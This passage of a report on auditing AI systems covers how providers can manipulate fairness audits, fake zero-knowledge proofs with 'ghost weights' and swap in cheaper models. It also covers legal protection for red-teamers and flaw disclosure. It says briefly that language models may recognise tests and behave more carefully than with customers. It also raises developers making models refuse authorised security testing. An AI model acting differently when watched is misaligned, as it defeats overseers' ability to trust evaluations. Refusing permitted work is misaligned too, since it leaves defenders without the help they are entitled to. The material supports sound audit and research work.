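Godinot and colleagues' theorem gives a number of changed answers that is enough for a deceptive provider to pass the audit reliably, but a provider may pass with fewer. The theorem therefore does not show that R²esPIR forces the provider to change many more answers, as they describe it. Of the 220 changes, about 209 come from the sampling margin and only ten from the unfairness that the bank wants to hide.

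A less cautious bank could make just those ten changes, which would bring the gap among the 2,000 candidates down to the tolerance. The gap in a random 400 of them would then have about an even chance of falling below the tolerance. Ten changes in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so the five canaries would again catch the bank about 2% of the time.

The table compares the bank's options. The second and fourth rows are rough estimates from a normal approximation. They assume that the model approves about half of all applicants and that the regulator tolerates a gap of 25 points.

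| The bank's choice | Answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance of detection with five canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known set of 400, excess removed | 2 | Certain, unless caught | 2% |
| Hidden set, no cheating | 0 | About 40% | None |
| Hidden set, excess removed | 10 | About 50% | 2% |
| Hidden set, just enough for a 95% chance | About 80 | About 95% | About 15% |
| Hidden set, published formula | 220 | At least 95% | 37% |

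An unfair bank that doesn't cheat still passes about 40% of the time, because 400 queries are too few to measure a one-point excess. The ten changes raise its chance of passing only slightly. Godinot and colleagues also give a refined formula that accounts for the regulator having sampled a sizeable part of the candidate set. It lowers 220 to 198, which is still far more than the approximation gives.

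The formula also works only if the regulator is very lenient. The gap among the candidates cannot be smaller than zero, so the bank can be guaranteed a 95% chance of passing only if the tolerance is at least as large as the sampling margin, which is 21 points here. With a tolerance of five points, the bank would not have that guarantee even if it removed the gap among the candidates completely. By the same approximation, a perfectly fair model would fail about a quarter of such audits. A larger audit set would reduce the sampling margin, whether or not the bank is cheating.

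R²esPIR still makes manipulation harder for the bank by hiding the audit set. If the bank knows the set, it can guarantee a pass with two changes and little risk of detection, but if the set is hidden, it has to choose between a reliable pass and a low risk of detection. Repeated audits make the low-risk option much less attractive, because a bank with even odds of passing each time would pass two independent audits a quarter of the time, and ten less than once in a thousand.

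### Credit, COMPAS and HateDay

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three datasets: one on credit card customers who might default, COMPAS, which contains risk scores for criminal defendants in the United States, and HateDay, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech. They trained a model on each and measured its gap between groups such as men and women, which gave seven settings. They assumed that the provider wants to hide half of its gap and have an 80% chance of passing. The results show what the formulas imply for realistic data, since no one acted as the cheating provider.

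The table gives three of the seven settings, with 50 canaries.

| Data and groups | Changes, known set | Detection, known set | Changes, R²esPIR | Detection, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, by gender | 38 | 20% | 152 | 36% |
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 68% | 156 | 90% |
| HateDay, by language | 7 | 1.5% | 26 | 2.8% |

The auditor was most likely to detect manipulation for COMPAS by race, where the provider had the largest gap to hide. HateDay was difficult because the gap was under one point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates. Godinot and colleagues suggest drawing the audit set so that it contains enough of each group.

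Detection roughly doubles in most settings because the provider changes twice the proportion of its answers under R²esPIR, which weakens the result. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings the tolerance is smaller than the sampling margin, so the provider cannot reach its target. In those settings they count the changes needed to remove the gap entirely, and their published figures put all seven settings in this category. The provider therefore removes all of its gap under R²esPIR but only half when it knows the audit set. If it removed half in both cases, the canaries would be about equally likely to catch it.

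The protocol can measure things other than fairness, such as how often the bank's chatbot helps with fraud. Each altered reply would change the measured rate by one divided by the number of prompts, so the bank would have to alter four replies to hide a one-point excess in a known set of 400 prompts. But R²esPIR needs a list of every possible question in advance, which a skilled red teamer can't provide because they write each prompt after reading the last refusal. A service that answered encrypted prompts would remove the need for a list. Godinot and colleagues consider this too demanding in practice, because computing on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model.

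### Auditors with knowledge of their own

An auditor may also know enough about the task to recognise implausible answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the auditor a set of cases with known correct outcomes. A lender that approves and rejects people merely to equalise approval rates between two groups will make more mistakes than a competent lender should, so the auditor can treat an unusual number of mistakes as a sign of manipulation.

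This works only if the auditor keeps its data private. If the provider knows what the auditor expects, it can look for answers that are both fair and plausible, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that it will always find them under their assumptions. They assume, among other things, that at least one such set of answers exists. If none did, the auditor could conclude that the provider was unfair before asking anything.

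Private data helps auditors detect manipulation, but in experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a dishonest provider could still conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers trained models to predict employment from US census records and to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. To simulate the dishonest provider, they applied four standard methods for making a model fairer only to the answers that the auditor would see.

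The researchers then varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. When the task was to recognise smiling, the amount of unfairness that the provider could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew. In the other three settings they plotted, it could still hide some at every audit size. Smiling is easy to recognise, so competent models make similar numbers of mistakes and an auditor can notice extra ones. On tasks where even unmanipulated models often make mistakes, a provider can pass off its manipulation as ordinary error. Lending is probably closer to these harder tasks, since nobody can predict very accurately who will repay.

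### Proofs and protected hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. In an audit, the bank would publish a commitment to its model's weights, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. It would then attach a proof to each decision showing that those weights produced it. The regulator could check the proof without seeing the model, and the bank could no longer change two answers out of 400.

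The proof takes far longer than the decision. On a desktop computer, Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.6 seconds to prove one decision by a model with 110 parameters, which normally makes a decision in about five millionths of a second. Proving one decision by an image classification network with 3.5 million parameters took about eight seconds. These times are tolerable for an audit of a few hundred decisions. For a continuous stream, a provider can prove a random fraction of decisions and add the others to a hash chain. Proving one decision in a thousand lowered the average time per decision for the smallest model to about 1.5 milliseconds, but left most decisions without a proof.

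Language models are much larger. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites zkLLM, a system that takes just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds at that size for the operations it covered. Its proofs certify how well a committed model scores on a set of texts, so they could be better suited to audits than to conversations. *NanoZK* (2026), another system for language models, explicitly excludes real-time chat. Its proofs hide information only from the verifier, so the provider still sees each prompt.

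Gong and colleagues show how a provider can produce valid proofs while running a smaller model than the one it declared. The provider fills most of the declared model with "ghost weights" that do no useful work. Some layers pass their input through unchanged, and in others only a small part affects the output. The provider then runs only the small model inside, and every proof is valid because the large model would have given the same output. Checking the proofs alone cannot reveal this, though testing the model's behaviour might. A customer may therefore pay for a large model and get a small one, but the provider still can't alter individual answers during an audit.

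*Trusted hardware* is much faster. The model runs in a protected area of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of which code and weights it loaded. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-billion-parameter language model with and without this protection on an Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres. The protected version produced about 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% less with a single request. With 64 requests, the first word also took 16% longer to arrive.

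That overhead is low enough for a provider to protect every reply. But customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a flaw in the chip's internal code, or information leaking from its physical operation, could defeat the protection. The provider also has to offer the service, and someone has to publish the digest of the approved weights for customers to compare against.

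| Method | What a good result shows | Cost | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prior knowledge | The answers are about as accurate as a competent model's | Collecting labelled cases and keeping them secret | The auditor's data and its estimate of normal error |
| R²esPIR | The provider fixed its answers without knowing which ones counted | Answering a larger set of questions | The cryptography, and whoever chose the candidates and canaries |
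| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | From under a second for a tiny model to minutes for a language model | The cryptography, and sometimes whoever set it up |
| Trusted hardware | The chip ran the stated code and weights | About 3–16% in the H100 test | The chip's manufacturer |

Zero-knowledge proofs look like the best choice for auditing a lending model on demand, since the model is small and the regulator doesn't have to trust a chipmaker. Trusted hardware is the only one of the four methods that could practically cover every conversation with a large chatbot.

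All four methods also depend on an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a group of auditors who pool their results, where one secretly works for the provider and reports false figures. A cryptographic proof may show that the group added up its figures correctly, but not that the figures match the model's real answers. The proposed defence compares each auditor's new report with its past reports over many rounds.

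### Whether customers get the audited model

The bank could commit to a fair lending model, use it to answer the regulator honestly, and use a different model for customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the *deployment integrity gap* and acknowledge that their proofs do not close it. R²esPIR has the same weakness, since it fixes a table of answers but does not check what the bank does afterwards.

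Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage such a switch can do. Their company must keep the answers that the auditor has already seen but can change all the others. If it could widen the gap by changing *N* answers, the auditor has checked *B* answers, and the larger group has $s_{\max}$ members, the company can always increase the gap by at least

$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

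Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, and the audited model approves half of each group, so the gap is zero. The bank could create a gap by approving the 250 people it had rejected in one group and rejecting the 250 it had approved in the other, so *N* is 500. If the regulator checks 400 applications and chooses them as well as possible, the bank can still make 100 of those changes and create a gap of 20 points. If the regulator chooses at random, it will block only about 200 of the changes, and the bank can create a gap of about 60 points.

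These figures assume that the bank can give any answer to any applicant. Verma and colleagues found smaller increases when they allowed only ordinary types of model, because a model that learns general rules can't change one applicant's result without affecting others. But a bank could add a list of exceptions that override the model instead of retraining it.

Secrecy would also help. If the bank never learned which 400 answers the regulator had retrieved, it wouldn't know which ones to preserve. The regulator could later submit some of the same applications through the ordinary website and compare the results.

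A language model provider's most common motive for switching models is probably money. The provider can charge for a large model and answer with a smaller one, or with a *quantised* copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Cai and colleagues tested whether customers could detect the substitution. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from its quantised copy's text were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model to identify itself didn't help either, because models can usually give their family name correctly but not their size, and the provider can instruct a model to give a different name.

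Statistically comparing many replies can reveal a substitute model when it produces every reply. But when the provider used the substitute for only 20% of requests, the test Cai and colleagues tried flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Meta reportedly cleaned up the searches it expected. Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next words, gave a stronger signal, but the auditor needs its own copy of the genuine model for comparison, and the provider can stop releasing the scores.

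*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test that detected occasional model substitution more reliably than earlier methods. The test takes one reply from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model, and checks where the service's reply ranks among them. If the service is running the model it claims to, its replies should fall evenly across the ranks over many prompts.

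Honest providers can also fail these tests. When Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely next word, commercial services never exactly matched the same models' output on the researchers' own machines, probably because of differences in hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore proposes comparing a service with a range of legitimate set-ups, and *CertClaim* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that rely on a single reference. For example, if the bank's supplier changed its standing instructions, such a test could wrongly indicate that it had swapped the model.

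Substitution can also mislead people who study models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow" services that resell access to well-known models without the developers' involvement. It calls a service deceptive only when the service's replies match a specific model other than the one it sells. A researcher who tests safeguards through such a service may publish findings about the wrong model.

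### When the model recognises the test

Even if customers get the same model that the auditor tested, it may behave differently for them. Language models sometimes recognise a test from its wording or setting, and may then be more careful than they would be with a customer. This could happen without anyone at the provider intending it, for example as a result of training on many examples that resemble safety tests.

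Cryptography offers little protection against a model that behaves differently when tested. A zero-knowledge proof can verify which weights produced a reply, but it will be valid whether those weights refuse a request for help with fraud because it looks like a test or comply because it looks real. R²esPIR hides which of 2,000 prompts count towards the audit, but the model may recognise all 2,000 as test prompts.

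If a safeguard fails in an obvious test, the failure is still valid evidence. A refusal in such a test is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, since the model might not refuse a customer who made the same request. Access to the model's internal activity may reveal that it detected the test, but finding no sign of detection would not prove that it didn't.

Auditors can make their prompts harder for a dishonest provider to recognize by basing them on real conversations and sending them from ordinary customer accounts at ordinary times. But an honest provider may then mistake the auditor for a fraudster and close the account.

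## Legal protection for researchers who test deployed models

A tester who wants to know whether a model will help with fraud has to ask it to. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services for purposes including illicit activities, weapons development and the promotion of self-harm. OpenAI also forbids its business customers to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". Someone who tests a model without the provider's permission therefore usually breaks the contract that gives them access, and the provider can close their account even if they meant to report everything they found.

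*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. It omits most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, but it does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copies existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Researchers in such cases soon lose hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it harder to open new accounts.

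### What researchers avoided

Longpre and colleagues also collected impressions from informal discussions among themselves and others who test models. Many researchers waited to see what happened to the first people to try something, then copied whatever had gone unpunished. They had an incentive to choose tamer subjects, such as attacks that produce text instead of images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts, because nobody had told them whether they could publish a working jailbreak. Researchers also had the impression that knowing someone at a company made it easier to get into its access programme.

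Researchers did much of their testing on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run on their own machines without risking an account suspension. They also favoured OpenAI's models, which had a vast number of users and, in the experience of Longpre and colleagues, often lax enforcement. Because other providers were stricter, researchers may have tested some widely used models less.

These impressions come from a skewed sample, as the paper acknowledges. Everyone in it had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone who was deterred altogether, and nobody counted abandoned projects. The sample is good evidence that researchers worried about losing access, but not of how much research that worry prevented. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) adds that many researchers who find a flaw don't report it, or tell only one developer when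 the flaw affects several.

### The legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments, one of which is a *legal safe harbor*. The company promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. It treats the research as authorised and waives the contract terms that would forbid it. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company says publicly that the researcher acted in good faith.

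A *technical safe harbor* protects a researcher's account. Without it, a company that offers a legal safe harbor could still stop a study by closing the account. Under the technical safe harbor, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and it can't restrict research merely because the results might harm its interests. It also offers an access programme with independent and timely review, lets suspended researchers appeal, and reinstates those it suspended wrongly.

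In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company has included;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid harming users, disrupting systems or invading anyone's privacy;
- stop if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

Both commitments would cover any output that the usage policy forbids. In early 2024, the safe harbors that companies already offered mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account, and left out jailbreaks and hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, although a company embarrassed by a finding is badly placed to judge the person who published it. Longpre and colleagues consider denying companies this power the most important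 condition of a legal safe harbor.

Deciding which accounts deserve protection is harder. One option is to let universities and non-profits approve researchers, who would then use access keys that the company can trace to the institution. The institution would answer for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan acts as an intermediary in this way for researchers who study Meta's social media data. But a company could choose only friendly institutions, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that a US government research programme help pick them. The other option is a transparent appeals process for researchers whose accounts the company has suspended.

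Neither commitment can override criminal law. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason, and only a government can change that.

### What the hacking law covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has, and it allows private lawsuits. Someone who tests a chatbot usually has a valid account and types text into it, as the provider intended. The legal question is whether typing text the provider forbids makes the access unauthorised.

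In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as testing a computer solely to investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security or safety. Under the policy, calling something research does not protect a person who, for example, finds vulnerabilities in order to extort money from the owners.

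Many harmful outputs fit this definition badly. If a tester finds that the bank's chatbot gives worse advice to customers with foreign names, that is a serious flaw, but few security engineers would call it a vulnerability. A tester who uses a role-play to make the chatbot explain how to open an account under a false name can at least argue that a way around a safeguard is a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department to clarify this.

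The risk of prosecution is smaller than the gap suggests, because the same policy says that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. Its examples include exaggerating on a dating profile and using a pseudonym on a site that bans them. The tester who found worse advice for foreign names has at most broken the terms of service. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects this part of the policy with *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was allowed to use a database did not exceed his authorised access by searching it for an improper purpose.

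It is less clear whether the Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects researchers who jailbreak a model. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, comments published with the policy stress technical barriers as well as contractual limits. A prosecutor could argue that a model's safeguard is a technical barrier and that the researcher bypassed it. Mondaq also notes that the policy does not affect private lawsuits. A provider that dislikes a finding can still sue the researcher, whatever prosecutors decide.

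### The copyright exemption refused in 2024

US copyright law creates another possible risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers already had an exemption when Jonathan Weiss petitioned in the 2024 round for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. Supporters asked for it to include other harmful outputs.

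The Register recommended a refusal, mainly because the research probably didn't break section 1201 in the first place. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) considers three measures that researchers said they had to get around:

- **Accounts.** A password system does control access, but a suspended researcher who opens a new account uses a genuine password. Most district courts have held that this is not circumvention.
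- **Rate limits.** These only require users to send fewer requests. Researchers told the Office that they used software that waits longer after each error, which the Office thought was closer to compliance than to evasion.
- **Safeguards.** An access control requires something like a key. A safeguard lets through an almost unlimited variety of prompts, and nothing in the evidence suggested that a system processes a jailbreak differently from any other text.

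The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. It thought that a researcher who tricks a model into revealing its hidden standing instructions does circumvent a technical measure, but the U.S. Copyright Office was not persuaded.

The Office concluded that providers' control of their own platforms, through contract terms and enforcement, was the obstacle to the research. An exemption would not make Midjourney reopen an account. It might even do harm by implying that similar research without an exemption is illegal.

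Supporters had also argued that fear of section 1201 deterred researchers, but the Office found no specific example of a project that anyone had dropped because of it. In one study, researchers cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated failed jailbreaks led to suspensions. They reported no trouble testing models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Southen opened two more accounts after Midjourney banned him, lost both, and still finished his project. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, pointed to the many signatures on an open letter about the lack of legal protection, but signing a letter takes little effort and does not show that anyone changed their research.

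The Copyright Office was probably right that section 1201 itself deters few people. It accepted that there was some evidence that the threat of account suspension prevents research, but its reasoning doesn't establish how much. People who never start a project because they fear losing their account rarely leave a record of that decision.

Supporters of the petition found some comfort in the refusal, which HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* both describe as a partial success. A researcher sued by a company over a jailbreak can now quote the Copyright Office in defence. But the Office stressed that the evidence before it was thin, so a court with a fuller record could decide differently.

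The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), anyone who supports a new exemption has to submit evidence by 7 December 2026.

### The EU and the UK

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their adversarial testing, but it gives outside testers neither a right of access nor immunity from lawsuits. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, encourages but does not require member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers. Like the Justice Department's policy, it concerns security vulnerabilities, so it may not protect someone who studies biased advice from models.

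In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorised access a crime and included no defence for good-faith research. The security minister said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one. Meanwhile, some public bodies have promised security researchers a safe harbour. HackerOne lists the Ministry of Defence among the organisations that offer one.

### What companies promise

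In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. In January 2026, HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any company using its platform can adopt to promise such protection. It covers the investigation of a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". "Unintended outcome" includes a chatbot giving worse advice to some customers, which the Justice Department's definition may leave out.

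A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers. It also exempts their work, "on a limited basis", from terms that would interfere with it. If someone else sues them, the company promises to confirm that they acted in good faith. Researchers lose the protection if, for example, they withhold findings until somebody pays them or copy the system to build a competing product.

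The company can't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to consult best practices and standards. It doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, so a determined company could still stall.

| Protection | Harmful outputs that are not security flaws | Lawsuit by the provider | Loss of the account |
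|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Uncertain | No effect | No effect |
| Legal safe harbor (Longpre and colleagues) | Covered | Ruled out | No effect |
| Technical safe harbor (Longpre and colleagues) | Covered | No effect | Limited, with a right of appeal |
| HackerOne's AI statement | Covered | Ruled out | Some terms waived, but no promise of an appeal or reinstatement |

The statement applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, as HackerOne (2026) emphasised when announcing the framework. If a bank adopts it, a tester may attack the bank's chatbot without fear of a lawsuit from the bank, but the developer of the underlying language model has made no such promise. The statement also protects research "reported to us", so it is unclear whether it covers a tester who tries 300 prompts and finds nothing to report.

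Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI statement, whereas its older safe harbor for security research is on by default for new programmes. Opting in doesn't widen the list of systems that researchers may test, so a company could display the badge on its profile and still leave its chatbot off the list.

The big developers have their own arrangements. OpenAI, for example, says it values hackers who act in good faith, and it pays for reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Its usage policies let people appeal decisions. OpenAI also has a network of outside red teamers, but it selects the members and commissions the work. According to Johnson, this work amounts to five to ten hours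 a year for some members. The network is useful to OpenAI but does not replace researchers who choose their own questions.

Anthropic's disclosure policy, which Johnson quotes, protects people who test information systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. They may do only the minimum needed to prove that the vulnerability exists, and must not tell anyone else about it without notice from Anthropic. The company says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. The limit on testing makes sense for a server, where one successful break-in proves the vulnerability, but it suits model testing less well because a tester has to repeat a jailbreak many times to learn how often it works.

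In early 2024, Google had a bug bounty and gave users some justification when it enforced its usage policy, but Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at either Google or Anthropic. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. The restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity, so someone who wants to run the same test on all five companies' models has to satisfy five sets of rules. The paper also identifies complications for security researchers in particular.

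### Researchers who use a model to test other systems

A safe harbor for testing a model doesn't protect a researcher who uses the model to look for security flaws in a bank's payment software. The bank can give its permission in writing, but the model's provider usually can't see that permission.

New state laws could make providers more cautious. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills have become law. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and the review finds that none regulates researchers or makes them liable for anything. The bills also contain no safe harbor for authorised research that uses a model.

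The bills differ in how they describe the danger from cyberattacks:

| Measure | What the developer must plan for | Is an authorised test included? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506 (not law) | A cyberattack that a model conducts or assists | The wording makes no exception for one |
| Laws in California, Illinois and New York, and a Massachusetts bill | A cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Not if a person directs it, but an autonomous scanner might be |
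| Connecticut's law | The same, but only if the access is unauthorised | No |
| New Jersey's bills | Weapons, autonomous crime and models that evade control | Cyberattacks are not named |

Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system, or makes them unavailable. If a bank has agreed to a test of its payment software, the test is not a cyberattack under this law, even if an AI agent carries it out overnight unsupervised. Disclose.io recommends the definition to other states but points out that, although developers don't have to plan for authorised tests as a risk, they can still refuse to help with them.

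The bills also set very high thresholds. Most of those that name cyberattacks use the same threshold as the Illinois audit law, but the Michigan bill and Illinois HB 3506 raise the required number of deaths or serious injuries from 50 to 100. Ordinary security tests come nowhere near causing that much harm. Disclose.io is concerned that developers will restrict the abilities that could lead to such a disaster. A model that can find a hole in a bank's payment software might also find one in a power grid, and a developer with a legal duty to reduce that risk has one more reason to make the model refuse both requests.

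Disclose.io labels this chilling effect an inference, and the evidence is thin. Its review notes that the leading developers refused requests for help with hacking before anyone drafted these bills, so refusals today don't show that the laws caused them. A better test would be to give models the same authorised tasks before and after a law takes effect, and to compare developers the law covers with smaller ones it doesn't. A new model released in the same month could still confound the result.

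Governments can also restrict researchers' tools more directly. On 12 June 2026, US export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic models with offensive cyber abilities. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 named organisations that run critical infrastructure in the United States, while Fable 5 remained blocked, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), Disclose.io's newsletter. An independent researcher would not have been on that list. The episode shows that defenders can lose tools because of fear of misuse, but it was unrelated to the state bills.

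A provider that wanted to help authorised testers would need a way to check their authorisation, such as verifying defenders before giving them access. Writing "the bank has agreed to this" in the prompt doesn't prove authorisation, since a thief can write the same thing.

### When a misuser claims to be a researcher

People acting in bad faith can try to claim any safe harbor. For example, a fraudster whom the bank catches using a jailbreak can say it was research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, rather than on what they call themselves. Protection requires avoiding harm and reporting the flaw, so it would not cover someone who used the jailbreak to open false accounts or who told nobody about it. The safe harbor also does not legalize anything that was already a crime.

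This answer is convincing for lawsuits. A company that promises not to sue people who meet the conditions gives up very little, because it can still sue everyone else.

The case for protecting researchers is less convincing for account suspensions than for legal claims. A provider has to decide within seconds whether to answer a prompt, and a fraudster may have used the answer long before anyone reviews the case. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell researchers from malicious users without notable costs to the developer. If the only protection is an appeal, the provider can suspend everyone on the same terms and restore the accounts of those who show good faith. A fraudster gains almost nothing from this, but an honest researcher may lose weeks, and the provider may have replaced the model by the time the account reopens. Approving researchers in advance avoids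 the interruption, but it also creates accounts with looser moderation, which are worth stealing.

Someone misusing a model might also file a report only after the provider notices. Longpre and colleagues sketch a system in which researchers register their plans before they start. The researcher could anchor a digest of the plan, as with an audit trail, to prove later that the plan existed before the first prompt. A criminal could register a plan as cover, but would have to report the jailbreak promptly to keep the protection, which would give the provider a chance to fix it.

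## Reporting flaws and incidents

Most safe harbors protect researchers only if they report what they find. Software companies have handled such reports for decades through *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, but AI companies have no equally established procedure. A *flaw* in an AI system is any condition or behaviour that makes it possible to violate a safety, security or similar policy, even if nobody has been harmed. An *incident* is an event that caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Outsiders mostly report flaws to providers voluntarily, while new laws require developers to report some incidents to governments.

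### How software security handles a report

Suppose a tester discovers that a bank's payment software lets one customer read another's statements. Coordinated disclosure has four steps:

1. **Report.** The tester tells the software's maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce the fault.
2. **Triage.** The maker reproduces the fault and decides how serious and urgent it is.
3. **Fix.** The maker writes a patch, and the bank installs it.
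4. **Publish.** The maker and the tester describe the vulnerability publicly, usually under a number from CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

A maker could delay acting on a report indefinitely, so researchers usually set a deadline, often 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps when a maker ignores a report or when several makers share a vulnerability. It normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Some evidence suggests that publicity speeds up patching. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

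### Where AI flaws differ

A software vulnerability usually works every time under the same conditions, but a jailbreak may work only once in twenty attempts. An engineer who tries such a jailbreak ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A useful report therefore includes the number of attempts and the number that worked.

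The same problem affects the fix. A patch can remove a faulty line of code, while retraining a model or adding a filter may only make the jailbreak work less often. If the success rate falls from 20% to 2%, there is an 82% chance that ten test attempts will all fail, and the provider may think it has solved the problem. A fraudster would still have an even chance of success after about 35 attempts, up from three or four, so somebody has to decide whether the flaw counts as fixed.

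Providers can update a hosted model for every customer at once, which gives them an advantage over software makers, who have to wait for customers to install a patch. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

One jailbreak can work on models from several companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a universal flaw and finds little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so a tester who reports the flaw to one company may leave customers of the others exposed.

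Finally, some evidence is illegal to hold. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a tester may commit a crime by saving the image as proof or sending it to the developer, even if the image is synthetic and the tester's motives are good. Testers who follow the usual advice to keep a full record of the attack could therefore break the law.

### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Some belong to developers and cover only their own products. Others belong to bodies that coordinate security reports, or to public databases that collect them. This table shows seven of the 12.

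| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd form) | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne form) | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI programme | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
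| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |

Only three of the 12 systems, those marked "Yes", allow anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to a tester who broke a provider's terms of service to find a flaw and has no safe harbor.

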